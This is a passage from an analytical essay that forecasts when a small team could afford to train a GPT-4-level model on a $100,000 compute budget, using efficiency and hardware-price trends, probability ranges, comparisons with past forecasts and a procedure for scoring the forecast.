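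The faster rates in the table are harder to reconcile with what small teams have achieved. If methods had improved tenfold a year since March 2023, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $5,000 by August 2026. That month, *Puro-2B* (2026) described a two-billion-parameter model whose developers spent just under $6,900 on computing. They trained it at low precision on consumer graphics cards, with a carefully chosen mix of data. The model approaches Qwen2.5-1.5B in performance, but Qwen2.5-1.5B is a small open-weight model far weaker than GPT-4.

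The Puro team wasn't trying to match GPT-4, and we can't tell from one project what the best result for $6,900 would be. But the shortfall is too large for ordinary inefficiency to explain. The same paper estimates that reproducing SmolLM3-3B, a somewhat larger open model, would cost over $700,000, so a team that follows an expensive recipe can exceed a $100,000 budget even with a small model.

### From fixed rates to a range of dates

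A forecast made now should start from today's rental prices. At $2.95 an hour, repeating GPT-4's computation on H100s would cost about $43 million. That is slightly more than Cottier and colleagues' estimate for the original run, because they estimated the cost to a company that owns its chips. Renting was typically about twice as expensive, so a renter would have paid roughly $80 million in 2023. The renter's cost has therefore fallen by a little under half, while a gain of 38% a year would have cut it by 70%.

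Since $43 million is 430 times the budget, the team needs a 430-fold reduction from better methods and from any further fall in rents. Efficiency has been rising since March 2023, 3.7 years ago, but only future hardware gains still count. Let a be the yearly efficiency gain in logs, h the yearly hardware gain in logs, and s the number of years after November 2026. The run becomes affordable when

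**a(3.7 + s) + hs = ln(430)**

The next table replaces each fixed number with a range.

| Input | Middle value | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cost of GPT-4's computation today | $43 million | $27 million to $69 million |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 3.5-fold | 2- to 6-fold |
| Yearly gain in rented computing per dollar | 38% | 15% to 65% |

The cost range reflects uncertainty about how much computation OpenAI used. The efficiency range, two- to sixfold a year, comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which bases it on a 2024 study. It happens to match the range from OpenAI's open-weight models. The report doesn't describe this as an 80% range, so treating it as one is a judgement. The low end of the hardware range allows for rents continuing to fall as slowly as they have since 2023.

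With the middle values, a is 1.24, h is 0.322 and the equation gives an s of 0.93, or November 2027. If the three inputs are independent and lognormally distributed, there is a 19% chance that such a run was already possible in November 2026. If it wasn't, the chance that it becomes possible is 10% by the end of February 2027, 50% by March 2028 and 90% by October 2030. Assuming it wasn't possible then moves the median from November 2027 to March 2028 because it rules out the fastest rates.

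This calculation omits the yearly shocks that accumulate in the random-walk formula. Over a year or so, a typical shock to hardware prices would shift the date by only two or three months.

The choice of efficiency range changes the answer much more. The newsletter's guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, implies a 70% chance that a $100,000 run could already match GPT-4. Scher's range of 2 to 200, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, implies a 78% chance. Both ranges are better suited to a team that can learn from a stronger model than to one that has to start from scratch. The newsletter itself expresses doubt about tenfold as a long-run rate, since it implies a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not that different.

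Ho and colleagues also took the view of a team with a fixed budget and estimated how much more capability the same computation yields each year. Their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on their scale, a sixteenfold spread, so the uncertainty doesn't come from asking how much less computation a given capability needs.

### Allowing for breaks and shared errors

A break in the hardware trend would hardly affect this forecast. If rents never fell again, the middle date would move from November 2027 to about the end of January 2028. If rents doubled and then resumed their decline, it would move five months later. But if efficiency gains stopped tomorrow, the rest of the cost reduction would have to come from cheaper chips, and the middle date would be June 2031.

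A forecaster can allow for such a break by giving it a probability. If there is a 10% chance that efficiency stalls completely from now on, the median date moves only from March to late April 2028, but the date by which affordability is 90% likely moves from October 2030 to March 2032. The 10% is a judgement, not a measured frequency, but it seems reasonable because the switch to transformers can't happen twice and companies may stop publishing their methods. A break in the hardware trend would matter much more for a target whose cost still had to fall a millionfold.

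The inputs may also be wrong together, as several of Cotra's were. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that measured efficiency has risen so steadily mainly because notable models have used 4.1 times as much computation each year and the best new methods help more in larger runs. If so, anything that slows the growth of computation also slows the measured gain in efficiency. Scharre mentions this possibility and the opposite one, that researchers short of computing would put more effort into better methods.

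If the errors in the two yearly rates always moved together, the late end of the range would move from October 2030 to September 2031, before any allowance for a stall. The median would barely change. The correlation therefore matters to planners who need to be 90% sure, but not to those who only need the most likely date.

### The rest of the bill

If the $100,000 also has to pay for experiments and failed runs, the affordability date is later. Cottier and colleagues' median figure for a whole project's computation is 2.2 times that of its final run, which adds about six months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went on the final runs of released models. A team that needed the same proportion of exploration would wait about 18 months longer than if it paid only for the final run. A follower should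 need much less exploration, because it can learn from the leader what works.

Wages need separate treatment because they don't fall 4.8-fold a year as the computing cost does here. At industry pay, ten people's wages would use up the $100,000 budget in about 100 hours, so a professional team may never be able to do the entire project for that amount. The forecast is more useful to students, volunteers, or organisations that already pay their staff from another budget.

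### Which past forecasts are comparable?

Confidence in this range should depend on which earlier forecasts it resembles. Forecasts of component prices have the best-tested record. Farmer and Lafond measured the errors of such forecasts, and Cotra's forecast of how much computing a dollar would rent was nearly right. That record supports extending a measured rate with an error range. But with a threefold efficiency gain, chips account for only 23% of the fall in cost, measured in logs. Past errors in forecasting memory or transistor prices are little help in estimating the error in the other 77%.

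The forecast can also reasonably be compared with past promises of access, because it is about what a small team could do. A price overshoot like the $100 laptop's 70% would delay the $100,000 run by only four months, since the cost of such a run is falling so fast. But the laptop reached far fewer users than promised, and cheaper PCs undercut Ellison's network computer. Training a GPT-4 equivalent faces even stronger competition, since anyone can download for free an open-weight model that is at least as good. The record of access promises is therefore a good reason to doubt that many teams will train such a model, though it does little to justify a later date for when they could afford to.

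Forecasts of AI efficiency are the most relevant here, because the affordability date depends heavily on efficiency. Cotra and Davidson both badly underestimated it, and someone who gives this record the most weight would move the whole range of dates earlier. But these forecasts all covered the same few years and drew on much the same evidence, so they amount to little more than one observation. The two- to sixfold range for efficiency also comes from measurements made since then, so raising it because Cotra was too low would correct for her mistake twice.

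Each record is best used for the part of the forecast it covers. The record on component prices can set the error range for rents, recent efficiency measurements can largely determine the date, and the record on access promises can temper claims about how many people will then gain access.

### Yudkowsky's objection to using trends

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this way of forecasting altogether. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarises his argument against Cotra's report. Yudkowsky didn't trust her estimates of how much computation human-level AI would need. He also expected a change of method too large for any steady rate of algorithmic progress to represent, just as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price but people could in 1920. He thought researchers would look hard for such a change, so AI would arrive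 sooner than the trends implied, whether through existing methods or new ones.

Alexander replies that no such change had occurred by 2026 and that progress had stayed smooth, though he grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates.

The first half of the objection has little force against a forecast about GPT-4, because OpenAI has already trained it and estimates of the computation it used differ by less than a factor of four. Cotra had to guess the computation needed for something nobody had built. The second half still applies. A new method could cut the cost a hundredfold within a year, and the range assigns that almost no probability. Six years without such a breakthrough is only weak evidence against this possibility, because breakthroughs of that size would be rare even if Yudkowsky were right. A new method could only make the run affordable sooner, so his argument, if taken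 seriously, supports moving the early end of the range to an earlier date without changing the late end.

A government that relies on high costs as a safeguard needs a date for when to stop, even if it refuses to extend trends. If it does nothing, it still assumes a date implicitly. Alexander complains that many of Cotra's critics took her model's uncertainty as permission to assume that nothing would change soon. A government in this position has more reason to plan around the 10% date than the median.

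### A procedure

1. **Name the target, the budget and the buyer.** "As good as GPT-4" should mean equalling the March 2023 version on a fixed set of tests chosen in advance, because, as Epoch AI found, measured efficiency gains depend on the test and the pass mark. Here the budget is $100,000 in 2026 dollars for the final run. The buyer is a team of about ten that pays listed rents and uses public methods and data, without training on a stronger model's outputs.

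2. **Give a range with probabilities.** If the run wasn't already possible in November 2026, the chance that it becomes possible is 10% by March 2027, 50% by the end of April 2028 and 90% by March 2032. These figures include the 10% chance of a stall.

3. **State what would change it.** If H100 rents halved, the middle date would come about five months earlier. If independent tests showed that the smaller OpenAI model matches GPT-4, and that a team could repeat its training without a teacher, the middle date would be early 2027. If serious attempts still cost $1 million at the end of 2027, efficiency would have risen only about twofold a year, and the middle date would move to early 2030.

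4. **Set a date for scoring.** The first check should be on 30 April 2028 and the last on 31 March 2032, using published GPU-hours and the rents listed on the day of the run. Because a free model of the same quality is already available, it's possible that nobody will try. In that case the forecaster should record the forecast as unresolved, since a lack of attempts doesn't show that the run was too expensive.
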